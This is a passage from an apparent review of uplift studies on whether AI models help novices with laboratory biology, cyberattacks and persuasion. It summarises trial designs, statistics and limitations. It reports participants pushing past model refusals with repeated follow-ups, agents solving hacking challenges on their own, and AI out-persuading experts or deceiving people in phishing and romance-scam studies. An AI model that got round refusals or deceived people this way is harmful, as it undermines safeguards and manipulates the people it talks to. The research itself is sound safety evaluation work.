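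Few scores in this study were close enough to the maximum to hide differences, which is called a ceiling effect. Floor effects, where scores are too low to show differences, were a bigger problem. Both groups scored zero on one coding task, so that task could not show whether models helped.

Ceiling effects will matter more if researchers repeat the study with newer models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that models had come close to perfect scores on most public biology question sets, except the Virology Capabilities Test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a score of 80.7% on practical questions from LAB-Bench. The best model in the novice study scored 60.5%, although the two may not have used the same questions. The best scores on the full virology test are only a little over half, which leaves room for higher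 scores.

A more basic limitation of these tests is that someone has already defined the problem and written down the answer. Multiple-choice options also help participants. One member of the control group worked mostly by eliminating answers, which is impossible when an experiment fails and there is no list of possible causes. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found that models did best on well-documented, code-centred tasks and were closer to the level of human experts on work that needed biological creativity. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every expert on SecureBio's question sets, but SecureBio found that it still needed human input in open-ended work because its judgement was limited.

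Novices are poorly placed to make that judgement. In the study, people with models were more confident than the control group at every stage, and somewhat better at knowing when they were right. But when they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake on a test loses only one question, but in a laboratory it can ruin weeks of work. This may partly explain why Active Site's trial found no significant gain on its core tasks.

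## Do models help novices do the work in a laboratory?

A novice who has the right answer still has to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong. Few studies have tested whether a chatbot helps with this, because each study needs a working laboratory, safety staff and people who will spend days or weeks there. The largest by far, Active Site's trial with 153 novices, found a small and uncertain benefit. According to METR, this surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had tried to predict the result.

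### Skill that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to write down or teach because it comes from experience. Biologists rely on it to keep a culture free of contamination and to see at a glance whether cells are healthy. Chatbots mostly supply text, so many people expected them to help beginners least with work that depends on tacit knowledge.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an essay from SecureBio. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily skill. "Communal" tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members each know part of the work. A chatbot trained on enough technical writing might well supply the weak kind. It can't give anyone muscle memory, although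 it might suggest what to practise.

Jia and colleagues argue that laboratory inexperience is a weaker barrier than people assume, because the basic skills are fairly quick to learn and misuse may not require the difficult ones. They estimate how long each takes to acquire:

| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
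| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

These are the judgements of experienced scientists, not measurements. As evidence that basic skills are widespread, the essay cites the 131,500 or so degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter a biological engineering competition each year. But most of those people had teachers to correct their mistakes, so the figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work when someone teaches them, not that they can learn it alone with a chatbot.

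### Two small pilots

Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2025. A pilot of that size can test whether the instructions are clear and how much supervision novices need, but it can hardly measure uplift. If four people have a model and four don't, a one-sided test is significant at the 5% level only if all four with the model succeed and all four without it fail. Three successes with the model and none without it would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

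Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos with ten employees of the laboratory who had never done this kind of work. Participants had three days to put a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. Anyone who failed could try once more. On the first attempt, nine of the ten passed the first day, but only four passed the second. Everyone who reached the third day passed it.

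ChatGPT's advantage shrank when people got another try. After two attempts, four of the five people with ChatGPT had finished, compared with three of the five without it. A chemical test then confirmed the protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur half the time on either measure.

The pilot was more useful for teaching the researchers how to run such a study. They first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, expecting beginners to prefer it to text, but the volunteers found it distracting and mostly relied on the written instructions. After the researchers switched to a text model that could produce long research reports, invented instructions about equipment largely stopped. But the new model's answers were often so detailed that people lost time reading them.

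They also found that the task was too easy to reveal a difference between the groups, partly because a specialist helped anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, with a short time limit or mislabelled samples if it needs to be harder. This works if the model enables many people to complete a task they would otherwise fail. If the model helps only a little, almost nobody in either group will finish, as happened in Active Site's trial.

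### Eight weeks without a teacher

Active Site's trial ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 sessions totaling 156 hours. Participants got safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work or using the equipment. The researchers gave them only a goal for each task. Participants had to find a method, then choose materials from a stock list that included many they didn't need. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

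There were five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, as a warm-up
- keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations
- molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA into a larger piece
- using cells to produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample

The second, third and fourth tasks made up the core sequence. The researchers chose low-risk materials and biologically unrelated tasks, so that the products of one task would not help make something dangerous in another. They paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions.

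Only 5.2% of participants with models and 6.6% of those without completed the whole core sequence. The largest difference on any task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in speed on the other tasks.

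People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In the pooled estimate, the success rate was about 1.4 times as high with models (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), which suggests that the models probably helped a little.

### More help with cells than with DNA

The results for individual tasks don't fit the usual expectation about tacit knowledge. Growing cells depends on clean technique and a trained eye, which people normally learn from a mentor. Molecular cloning begins with work on a computer, choosing pieces of DNA whose sequences fit together, and a language model ought to be good at that. The success rates that the researchers assumed when they planned the trial reflect this expectation:

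| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models | Actual, internet only | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

The planners assumed that models would add 27 percentage points in molecular cloning and 5 in growing cells. Instead, the group with models did slightly worse than the control group at cloning and almost 14 points better at growing cells. The difference in cloning could easily be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the large gain the planners assumed.

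Novices also did surprisingly well without AI on the most manual tasks. More than half of the control group kept cells growing, and 78% passed the warm-up, compared with 82% of the group with models. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that people can learn basic techniques in weeks without supervision. Hong and colleagues write that success at growing cells was much higher than anticipated, though the control group's rate was close to the 53% in their own plan. The result mainly surprised people who had expected tacit knowledge to make this task hard.

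Video may explain part of this result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos can show what a healthy culture looks like and how an experienced person holds the tools, and everyone in the trial could watch them. A chatbot could therefore improve people's technique only by adding to what they were already learning from videos.

Some of the apparent benefit in producing a virus probably came from earlier success in growing cells. Only people who had grown cells could attempt the virus task, and 53 people with models qualified, compared with 42 without. Of those who qualified, 26% succeeded with models and 21% without, a narrower gap than the 18% and 12% in the full groups. The comparison is rough because the people who qualified were no longer randomly chosen, but it suggests that models helped mainly by getting more people to the virus task.

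### Time, numbers and use of the models

Hong and colleagues could not establish why the models didn't help more. The small number of participants could have hidden a modest gain, but it doesn't explain why the models didn't produce the large gains the planners expected in cloning.

People may also have run out of time. The researchers released the RNA task only at session 23, which left 17 sessions for it, and nobody could study or practise at home. Since the treatment group was ahead at almost every intermediate step, some of its members might have finished in another month. But the extra time would have helped the control group too, and people working from a mistaken plan would have gained little from it unless they found their mistake.

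Most participants clearly tried to use the models, though they may have used them badly. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some hardly used the models at all, while the heaviest user processed 1.4 million tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write).

Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant tendency for heavier or more experienced users to do better in the cell task, though one might expect this if poor use were the main problem. Heavier users did have somewhat higher odds of success (odds ratio 1.39), and the interval, from 0.71 to 2.73, is wide enough to include a fairly strong relationship. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit of asking them.

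Aptitude seemed to matter, since people in the control group who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to grow cells successfully. The relationship was about as strong among people with models, though less certain. If the models had made up for differences in ability, the relationship should have been weaker in that group. The trial found no sign of this, but it was too small to rule it out.

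Participants' experience suggests that the models had faults. People in the treatment group lost faith in the models even though they reported about the same effort and frustration as the control group. Joe Torres, one of the trial's two senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

### What people actually used

In an essay on the trial published in February 2026, METR asked how anyone would search hundreds of pages of transcripts for wrong advice from the models. SecureBio and RAND attempted this and reported the results in November. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how the team compared participants' transcripts with their laboratory notebooks.

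The team began with one decision in the cloning task. Before any physical work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and choose a suitable method for joining them, which can be done entirely on a computer. The team chose this decision because all the later work depended on it, the notebooks recorded what people did, and the researchers expected the models to give correct advice if they had enough context.

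Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the trial's original records counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to complete the task. From these records, it looked as if the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the bench, as one would expect if tacit knowledge were the barrier.

The notebooks told a different story. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, with the correct ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded:

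| | People with models |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the cloning task | 12 |

The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) calculated from the original records. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that nobody can know how the other 31 would have done with a workable plan, because they may have been less careful people who would have failed anyway. If they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be almost a third of the treatment group, compared with the 18% of the control group who did complete it.

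This is the best evidence so far of why the models helped so little with cloning. The transcripts show that mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, and more than half of the people who requested materials ended with a plan that could not have worked. Manual skill was still a barrier, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed, but it was a smaller one than some readers had inferred from the trial's headline result.

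These counts cover only people with models. The control group had to make the same decision without them, so the counts can't show that the models made anyone worse off. The two groups made correct requests at similar rates, but that doesn't answer the question, because the notebooks show that a correct request proves little. A count of workable plans in the control group would show whether the models' advice was better or worse than what people could work out from the internet.

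It is also hard to separate bad advice from bad questions. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2025 models handled poorly written questions much less well than 2026 models do. A model might have given the right answer to an expert who supplied every relevant sequence, but the wrong one to a novice who left out half of them. Both the novice's question and the model's inability to handle it would then have contributed to the failure. Training participants would help, as would a model that requested missing information.

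The analysis also found that newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that a future trial could therefore find greater uplift, and the counts support this. If bad advice stopped 31 of 60 people before they had a fair chance to try the laboratory work, better advice could make a considerable difference even if people's manual skills were no better.

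### High test scores and few finished projects

The laboratory results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose novices did much better on biology questions when they had models. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an essay comparing the two studies, explains the difference by separating mental work from physical work. It argues that models are removing the mental obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones, and that people are still limited by their dexterity and familiarity with equipment.

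That reading was reasonable when the essay appeared in March, but it doesn't fit the task results or the later transcript analysis very well. The treatment group had its largest lead in growing cells, which is very physical work, and many of its members failed at cloning because of a choice they could have made on a computer. The difference between computer work and bench work doesn't explain this pattern.

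The length of the work may matter more. Zhang and colleagues mostly used separate questions, so a wrong answer on one did not affect the next. In a laboratory project, each stage depends on the ones before it. If a project involves ten decisions and a novice with a model gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is about 35%. People can correct mistakes, but first they have to find out which decision was wrong. Models did not improve scores on Zhang and colleagues' long virology problem, even though it was done entirely on a computer, which fits this explanation.

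Feedback from an experiment is also hard to interpret. In the cloning task, participants could have their DNA checked within 24 hours. The check could show that the product was wrong, but a novice still had to work out whether the cause was the choice of DNA, the method or a handling mistake. Experts have seen such failures before and know which cause to check first. The Virology Capabilities Test describes each failure to the model, whereas a novice may leave out a detail the model needs to solve the problem.

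The fourfold figure also makes the test scores look better than they were. Even with models, novices got nearly three-quarters of the virology questions wrong. Their overall gain in accuracy was about 12 percentage points, close to the gain of nearly 14 points in the laboratory's cell task. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but the test and laboratory results seem further apart partly because one gain is described as a multiple and the other in percentage points.

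Both results can therefore be correct. Models greatly improved novices' performance on hard questions, but not enough that a novice would reliably succeed at weeks of work in which each decision depends on earlier ones.

*From Protocol to Pipette* raises a case that neither study covers, in which a novice uses a model to design an experiment and a laboratory with trained staff or robots carries it out. Success would then depend heavily on the quality of the plan and hardly at all on the novice's manual skill. The 2025 models gave people inadequate help with planning, but newer models have improved at it.

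### No public trial with 2026 models

Nobody has published a controlled laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, although the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic have all worked on laboratory uplift. Active Site's results are therefore still the best available, but they come from models that are more than a year old.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data, such as ambiguous images and conflicting observations. These tasks are closer to real laboratory work than questions based on polished figures from scientific papers. But the agents work alone, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much they would help a novice.

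The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 describes a more ambitious test by an outside company, Sequitur Research. According to the passage quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work, altering the DNA of three harmless organisms. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without human guidance. The simulation assumed a well-equipped, advanced facility. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result.

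The simulation tests whether a model can manage a long project without the novice, which Active Site's trial did not test. It can't replace a trial with people, because an amateur's real equipment may behave in ways the simulation's programmers didn't expect. It also has no control group. Finding out whether 2026 models help beginners with laboratory work will require another trial with beginners in a real laboratory.

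Money shouldn't be the main obstacle. According to METR's essay, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Skilled staff were harder to find, and a team of four worked on the trial for over a year. The essay notes that most of the costs are fixed, so letting participants use an additional model adds little. Comparing an old model with a new one would cost more, because each would need its own group of participants. Teams of experts, which the essay recommends including in future trials, would also be harder to recruit.

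The United Kingdom has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which could take on work of this sort. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab aims to speed up medical research and to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. A trial on the scale of Active Site's would use only a small part of that budget.

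## Do models make people better at cyberattacks and persuasion?

In cybersecurity and persuasion studies, participants can perform the task itself and researchers can measure the outcome directly, whereas no researcher can let volunteers make a dangerous virus. Volunteers can try to break into a computer that the researchers own, and the researchers record whether they succeed. Volunteers can also try to change the mind of someone who has agreed to take part, and the researchers measure how far that person's opinion moves or how much money they give to charity.

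These studies don't need graders to guess whether a written plan would work, but they still simplify the real situation. A practice computer usually has nobody watching for intruders, and a paid listener has already set aside time to listen.

Most cyber studies use "capture the flag" challenges. The organisers build a system with deliberate weaknesses and hide a piece of text, the flag, behind them. Anyone who submits the flag has solved the challenge.

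### From Meta's trial to RAND's

Meta ran an early trial of its model Llama 3 405B in 2024 with 62 employee volunteers (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each person spent an hour on one challenge with only search engines, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed.

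With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on these models, calls the uplift "insignificant" for both groups.

Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may explain some of the novices' gain. Other problems could have hidden a benefit from the model. Wan and colleagues mention that some volunteers may have felt more rushed in the second hour because it ran into their meetings, and that some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers while observers were watching.

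RAND avoided the practice problem by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 157 people, about half of whom had AI. The researchers tested several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

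Participants ranged from novices to technically skilled people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had up to eight hours to work on three "attack chains", each a series of linked tasks that made up a complete operation.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
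| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a gain of this size. If 20% of novices finished the easiest chain without AI and 38% finished it with AI, a trial would need about 96 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND's whole treatment group had fewer than 80 people, across all skill levels. The trial also had little chance of detecting uplift on the harder chains, because hardly anyone finished them.

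The speed figures cover only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the benefit. When people complete a task to different degrees, a measure that combines quality and speed can help. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares how well AI agents and people work out how software functions, borrows such a measure from a study of 48 people who worked with language models. The measure divides each person's score by the time they took.

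Safeguards also affected RAND's result. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups.

### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would be equal at every stage. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. They therefore advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer, and AI developers to avoid enabling people who could not otherwise become attackers.

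The trial's implications depend on whether the gain came from skills or motivation. A volunteer might give up after an hour of confusion, while a criminal who expects to make money might keep going without encouragement. If AI mainly motivated people, the trial could overstate how much it helps determined attackers. But that motivation could also increase the number of attackers, since some people who now give up early would continue. RAND inferred persistence from where in the chains the gain appeared. Recording when and why people stopped trying would test that inference more directly.

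RAND's larger estimates for novices suggest that AI narrows the gap between skill levels, but data from a hacking competition in which teams used AI agents suggest the opposite. An agent is a model that can run commands, look at the results and decide what to do next. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a good deal from AI, while less-skilled teams did worse with it. Hack The Box, the company that organised the competition, reports that 73.3% of AI-assisted teams that attempted at least one challenge completed successfully, compared with 46% of human-only teams.

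The competition had 120 teams with AI and 958 without, far more than any cyber trial. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those with it may already have been more skilled. The tools also differed from those in RAND's trial. A chatbot can explain the basics to a beginner, while someone supervising an agent may need enough knowledge to notice when it is taking the wrong approach. Either difference could explain why the two sets of results disagree.

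### When agents overtook the people using AI

A university competition gave an early sign that people might be limiting the models' performance. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 participants in the 24-hour event, which had 17 new challenges. The researchers gave them an AI assistant and analysed the 2,299 messages in their chats.

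Teams gave the assistant larger tasks as the competition went on. People with more expertise gave it detailed technical information, while novices often wrote vague requests and repeated them in the hope of a better answer. Afterwards, participants complained of faulty reasoning, code that didn't work and refusals. But the researchers also ran AI agents on the same challenges, and the agents did not have these problems. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 to run.

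Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting was often a bigger obstacle than the models' reasoning. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because their second-place score was the best of 12 combinations of agent software and model. The agents also all used Claude models, while participants could choose from many. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much the assistant helped.

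Four weeks after publishing its trial, RAND released *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. The models available in April 2026 solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. These included challenges that almost nobody in the trial had completed in eight hours with chatbots.

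The researchers' instructions to the agent contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, so they conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same result. If nobody succeeds without AI and some people succeed with it, the risk ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that AI has given people an entirely new capability.

The follow-up did not test novices, though. RAND's researchers ran the agent and stepped in when a process got stuck, which a beginner might find harder. In at least one case, a model also built on progress that another model had already made on the target system. A small trial in which novices ran the agent themselves would show how much these details matter, and would take days instead of months.

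The other limitation is that nobody was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues think such challenges may soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between models, and recommend tests in which defenders can detect an attack and respond. They also point out that AI may help the defenders, which tests of attackers alone don't measure.

### AI against champion debaters

Cyber trials can now compare people with and without AI on tasks that AI can do alone. The leading study of persuasion instead compared AI alone with people who had no AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from AISI, Oxford and other universities ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

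In the first three, listeners rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell listeners whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included members of the public, top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional charity canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

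| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

Before coaching, the AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only about 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

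Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners were poor at telling them apart.

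In the fourth experiment, each listener received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The experiment compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Relative to the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two effects, 14.7 pence, is better established (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The canvassers may do better in person, and the chat software could have slowed them down because it stopped people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply.

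The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted listeners again in September 2026. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original conversation. A single conversation could still matter in the days before an election or during a fraud, where the victim only has to pay once.

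### What a comparison with experts can show

Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether AI persuades better than people do. This comparison is more useful than an uplift figure for judging whether an organisation could replace its staff with AI. A campaign that already employs skilled persuaders might gain little from giving them a chatbot, but a lot from having the chatbot hold thousands of conversations itself.

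The results give a rough estimate of uplift for someone who lets the AI write every message. The AI outperformed ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, so that person could expect a gain of about that size, assuming they could instruct the AI as well as the researchers did. The researchers told it to use a strategy that earlier research had found most effective.

The results are a poor guide to what happens when a person holds the conversation and uses AI for ideas. That person would need time to read the suggestions, choose among them and write a reply. They might lose much of the benefit, since the AI lost its advantage when it had to work at human speed. A trial could test this by giving some debaters live access to the AI.

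A comparison with experts can also make a dangerous model look harmless. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested deceptive emails tailored to their recipients. In the control group, 12% of recipients clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by AI alone, and 56% for AI emails that a person could revise.

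The AI only matched the experts, but it didn't need their labour, which would make emailing large audiences far more expensive. Having a person revise the AI's emails added at most two percentage points. The experiment did not have beginners write emails with and without AI, so it can't show how much a model would help an inexperienced fraudster.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison over a longer period, for romance scams. In these scams, workers spend weeks winning a victim's trust before persuading them to invest in a fake scheme. In the study, 22 participants exchanged messages for a week with two partners. Participants believed both were people, but one was an AI. They complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human operator's, and they trusted the AI more.

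The study had only 22 participants, so the size of that gap is very uncertain, and complying with a request in a study risks much less than sending someone your savings. But the comparison is a good match for the real threat. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations and concluded that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that AI could take over. Such an operation may gain more from replacing workers than from making each one better.

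### When people write with AI

One large study compared the same people's writing with and without AI. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI then drafted another paragraph from each person's rating, notes or original text, and the person could edit the draft until it reflected their view. More than 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI.

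On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and thought the writers sounded 7.8 points more confident. The gains were largest for people who had written weaker paragraphs. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who had seemed confident gained 2.6. Chance may account for some of this difference, because a writer who happened to get harsh readers the first time would tend to score higher the next time even without AI.

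The researchers then tested the effects on 8,798 new readers. These readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and AI writing was more persuasive when it did more to change how readers saw the writer and the writer's opinions. This is good evidence that AI can make ordinary people's political writing more effective.

The study is weaker evidence about deliberate manipulation, because the writers were explaining their own views and had no particular reader to persuade. They also left 77% of the AI drafts unchanged, so the study mostly measured text that the model wrote and the person approved. In a closer test, people would try to persuade a reader of an assigned position, with or without AI, and would be rewarded for succeeding.

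### Larger, cheaper studies than in biology

Cyber and persuasion studies avoid much of the expense and danger of laboratory work, but only persuasion studies have become much larger as a result:

| | Laboratory biology (Active Site) | Cyberattacks (RAND) | Persuasion (AISI and Oxford) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 157 novices and technical people | 6,923 listeners and 295 human persuaders |
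| Time on the task | Eight weeks | Up to eight hours | About 14 minutes per political conversation |
| Task | Harmless laboratory work | Attacks on practice systems | Real conversations and donations |
| Main loss of realism | Safe materials and separate tasks | No active defenders | Paid listeners talking to strangers |

Listeners in the persuasion study earned about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost less than £3 in pay. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes earlier experiments with more than 76,000 participants, 19 models and over 700 political issues. With samples that large, researchers can detect differences of a few points and compare many models at once, which would be too expensive in a laboratory trial.

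Cyber trials are easier to run than laboratory trials but harder than persuasion studies. Software can record what participants do. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that novices in a laboratory need direct observation, both for safety and to collect data. But each person in a cyber trial still needs hours to attempt a realistic attack, and researchers have to find enough people at each skill level. RAND took about five months to run its trial, and by the time it published the results, AI agents could already complete tasks that its participants couldn't.

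Researchers can avoid some of this delay by replacing people with simulations. In a separate test of deceptive messages, Wan and colleagues had a language model play the victim in 250 conversations with each model tested. This was fast and cheap, but they acknowledge that real victims may behave differently. Researchers can use simulated victims to compare models, but not to measure how many people a model would deceive.

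Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another shortcut, a statistical formula that would predict uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, so that human trials would be needed only for occasional checks. RAND's two studies show how such a formula could fail. A formula fitted to data on people using chatbots in 2025 would not have accounted for attacks that the model carries out itself.

Testing a model alone is more informative than testing people who use it when the whole task takes place on a computer, the model can complete it from start to finish, and starting the model takes little skill. Practice hacking challenges appear to have met these conditions by April 2026, so a trial of novices using chatbots on them would now mostly measure how people use an outdated tool.

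Researchers can also repeat tests of models alone in ways that would be impractical with people. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack. The models got further with more computing power, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money might therefore get further with the same model, which a trial with a fixed chatbot subscription would not show.

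Persuasion has partly reached the same point, since AI can conduct the conversation by itself, but researchers still need human listeners to find out whether the AI persuades them. Laboratory biology has not, because a novice still has to do the physical work.

People assisted by AI are still worth testing when they contribute something the model lacks. For example, someone who uses AI to write to a friend has a relationship with the reader that a stranger's chatbot doesn't. In hacking, Tang and colleagues found that some challenges that were hard for agents were manageable for people, and vice versa. A skilled attacker directing an agent might therefore do better than either alone, especially against a defended network, but none of these trials compared the attacker, the agent and the two together.

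## How far can a result be carried from the study to the world?

An uplift study measures how much a model helps one group of people with one task. To conclude that the model makes mass harm more likely, a reader has to assume that the gain on the safe proxy task carries over to the dangerous one, and that real attackers would benefit about as much as the volunteers did. The reader also has to assume that someone will attempt an attack, that difficulty with this task was stopping them, and that they will succeed at everything else the attack requires.

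*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early research, argued that judging the biological risk from AI requires a sound account of how AI could increase it and a robust way to test that account. It found that the early studies were often speculative and used limited methods. Trials have improved a great deal since then, but each still covers only part of the path to an attack. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says testing the risk from end to end is very hard, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of where an attacker could use AI.

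### From a success rate to a number of attacks

An invented example illustrates what a trial contributes to an estimate of risk. Suppose 200 people want to cause mass harm, and one in 20 of them tries each year, making ten attempts. Each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and, if it does, a 5% chance that everything else goes right. That gives 10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century on average. Now suppose a trial finds that a model raises the laboratory success rate from 2% to 6%.

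| Assumption | Attempts a year | Success in the laboratory | Success at everything else | Average time between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | 2% | 5% | 100 years |
| The model helps as much as in the trial | 10 | 6% | 5% | 33 years |
| Half of the attackers can't get its help | 10 | 4% | 5% | 50 years |
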